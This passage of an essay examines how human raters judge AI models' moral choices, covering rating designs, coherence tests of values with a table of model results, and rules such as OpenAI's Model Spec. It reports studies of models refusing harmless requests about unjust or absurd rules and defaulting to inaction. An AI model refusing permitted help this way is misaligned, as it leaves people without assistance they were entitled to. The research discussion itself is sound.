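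Wolf's other complaints carry over more easily because they affect the people around the saint. She thought saints might be blind to the value of comedy and good cooking. A model with the same blindness would be a poor adviser to someone choosing between opening a restaurant and joining an aid agency. An assistant that stays loyal to its user only while this is best for everyone resembles the husband with one thought too many. The user can't fully rely on it, and Kahneman said the same of people who judge acts by their consequences. A preachy model could also annoy millions of people, far more than a preachy neighbour could. Raters who dislike a model for reasons like these have found a real fault, though it may be in the model's manner and not in its decision.

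### Asking raters better questions

Since some of raters' reactions are sound and others aren't, developers need ratings that separate the two. One easy change is to ask separately whether the act was right, what it suggests about the agent's character, and whether the rater likes the agent. Suppose a rater scores the honest review of the novel 6 out of 7 for the act, 4 for character and 3 for liking, and scores a flattering review 4, 5 and 6. The flattering review has the higher average, 5 to 4.3, but the lower score for the act.

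People can make these distinctions when researchers ask about them separately. In the study of women who helped either strangers or relatives, participants thought the one who helped strangers was just as moral but would be a worse friend. But separate questions don't help if raters misjudge the act itself, and dislike of the agent may still influence their answers about the act. The developer also has to choose which answers to train on. A model that keeps accounts should probably be trained on answers about the act, but people may reasonably want a companion model to be likeable as well.

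Developers can also check whether raters believe the facts of the case, since readers often doubt a thought experiment's premises. If the stated chance of fraud is 95% but a rater privately puts it at 30%, that rater is judging a different case when they object to freezing the account. The developer could discard the rating, or show raters the forged invoices and let them judge for themselves. But discarding ratings may remove the people who are best at noticing implausible claims.

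Another remedy is to use raters with no stake in the answer. This should avoid some of the resentment that psychologists found in people who had just turned down a good cause. A developer could ask a random half of the raters to face the agent's choice themselves before judging the agent. If both halves gave similar ratings, this resentment would be unlikely to explain them. But neutral raters are hard to find for questions about giving to strangers, and they can still share errors from their upbringing.

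### Showing patterns and testing coherence

A developer could show raters 20 reviews that the critic wrote for 20 authors, so that they can see whether it treats everyone alike. If it was as frank with a famous novelist as with a beginner, raters would have less reason to suspect it of envy or bullying. But reading 20 reviews takes much longer than reading one, and anyone who shortens the record has to decide what to leave out. This method also fails to expose a fanatic, who may apply a terrible principle consistently to everyone.

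Automated tests can cover many more cases. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of a statement with a desirable feature that gets steadily stronger. A model had to choose between each version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If it prefers curing 100 patients to one of these alternatives, it should normally also prefer curing 1,000 patients to that alternative. It passed the strict test for a ladder and an alternative only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

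| Model | Picked the better version when comparing two from the same ladder | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% |

These models nearly always identified the better version, but their other choices often didn't reflect this. GPT-5.4 models of every size did better with time to reason, but larger models weren't always more coherent. On average, models did worst on statements about personal freedom and religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because people disagree about these topics in the text that models learn from.

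The test is harsh because a model fails if its rate of choosing the ladder statement dips from 50% to 48%. It is also too easy, because a model that always chose the alternative, however good the ladder statement became, would pass with a constant rate of zero. Ajayi and colleagues report that the curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so this may explain some of its lead. Because the test measures only coherence, an agent that cared about nothing except national glory could get a perfect score. Ajayi and colleagues recognize that trust requires reasonable values as well as coherent ones.

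In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions within a single ethical theory. They asked three fairly small models differently framed questions about the same scenario, turned the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs. Between almost none and 78% of the pairs contradicted each other, depending on the theory and the scenario. But the questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some changes of answer may have been justified, just as someone can be willing to lie to a murderer but not to a customer without contradicting themselves.

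### Judging against written standards

Developers can also ask raters which answer follows the rules, instead of which answer is better. A rater who would have told the novelist "I loved it" can still see that OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits white lies by default and mark the honest review as correct. A published rule is also easier to challenge than a preference implicit in thousands of ratings. *SpecEval* (2025) and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describe ways to measure how well models follow documents like the Model Spec.

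OpenAI's reasons for its default rules resemble Hare's reasons for everyday principles. In theory, a model could work out many answers from higher-level principles, but doing this on the spot would be impractical and make its behaviour less predictable. The Model Spec also has a top level of rules that neither developers nor users can override. Most of these are prohibitions, as Barrington would recommend.

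But people wrote these rules, and their intuitions may have shaped them. Under the Model Spec, the model should default to inaction when two top-level rules conflict. This may be wise for a system whose mistakes could affect a huge number of users, but it also resembles the omission bias that researchers found in models' moral advice.

If a standard has a fault, a model that follows it well will have the fault too. Lazar and two colleagues tested whether models would help people get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would do no harm. GPT models refused nearly as often as they did when refusing was justified, while Claude and Gemini models were better at telling the cases apart. Lazar thinks the likely cause is OpenAI's Model Spec, which he believes makes models too deferential to authority. That is plausible, but a comparison between companies can't separate the effect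 of one document from the effects of everything else in the models' training.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to the model's judgment. Del Pinal and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Lazar argues that capable agents have to rely on judgment to some extent, because no list of rules can cover everything they will face. But this makes the model's conduct harder for raters to check. They need some wisdom of their own to tell whether a review was wise, while they can easily tell whether it contained a white lie. This brings back the credentials problem.

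Developers also rely on human judgment when they test and revise their standards. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company used AI models and human experts to create test prompts, and Guo and Wolfe describe the Model Spec as a living document that changes with feedback. If enough users complained that a model had been cold about their novels, OpenAI might relax its rule against white lies. But OpenAI couldn't tell from the number of complaints whether the rule had been wrong, because users would complain about unwelcome honesty either way.
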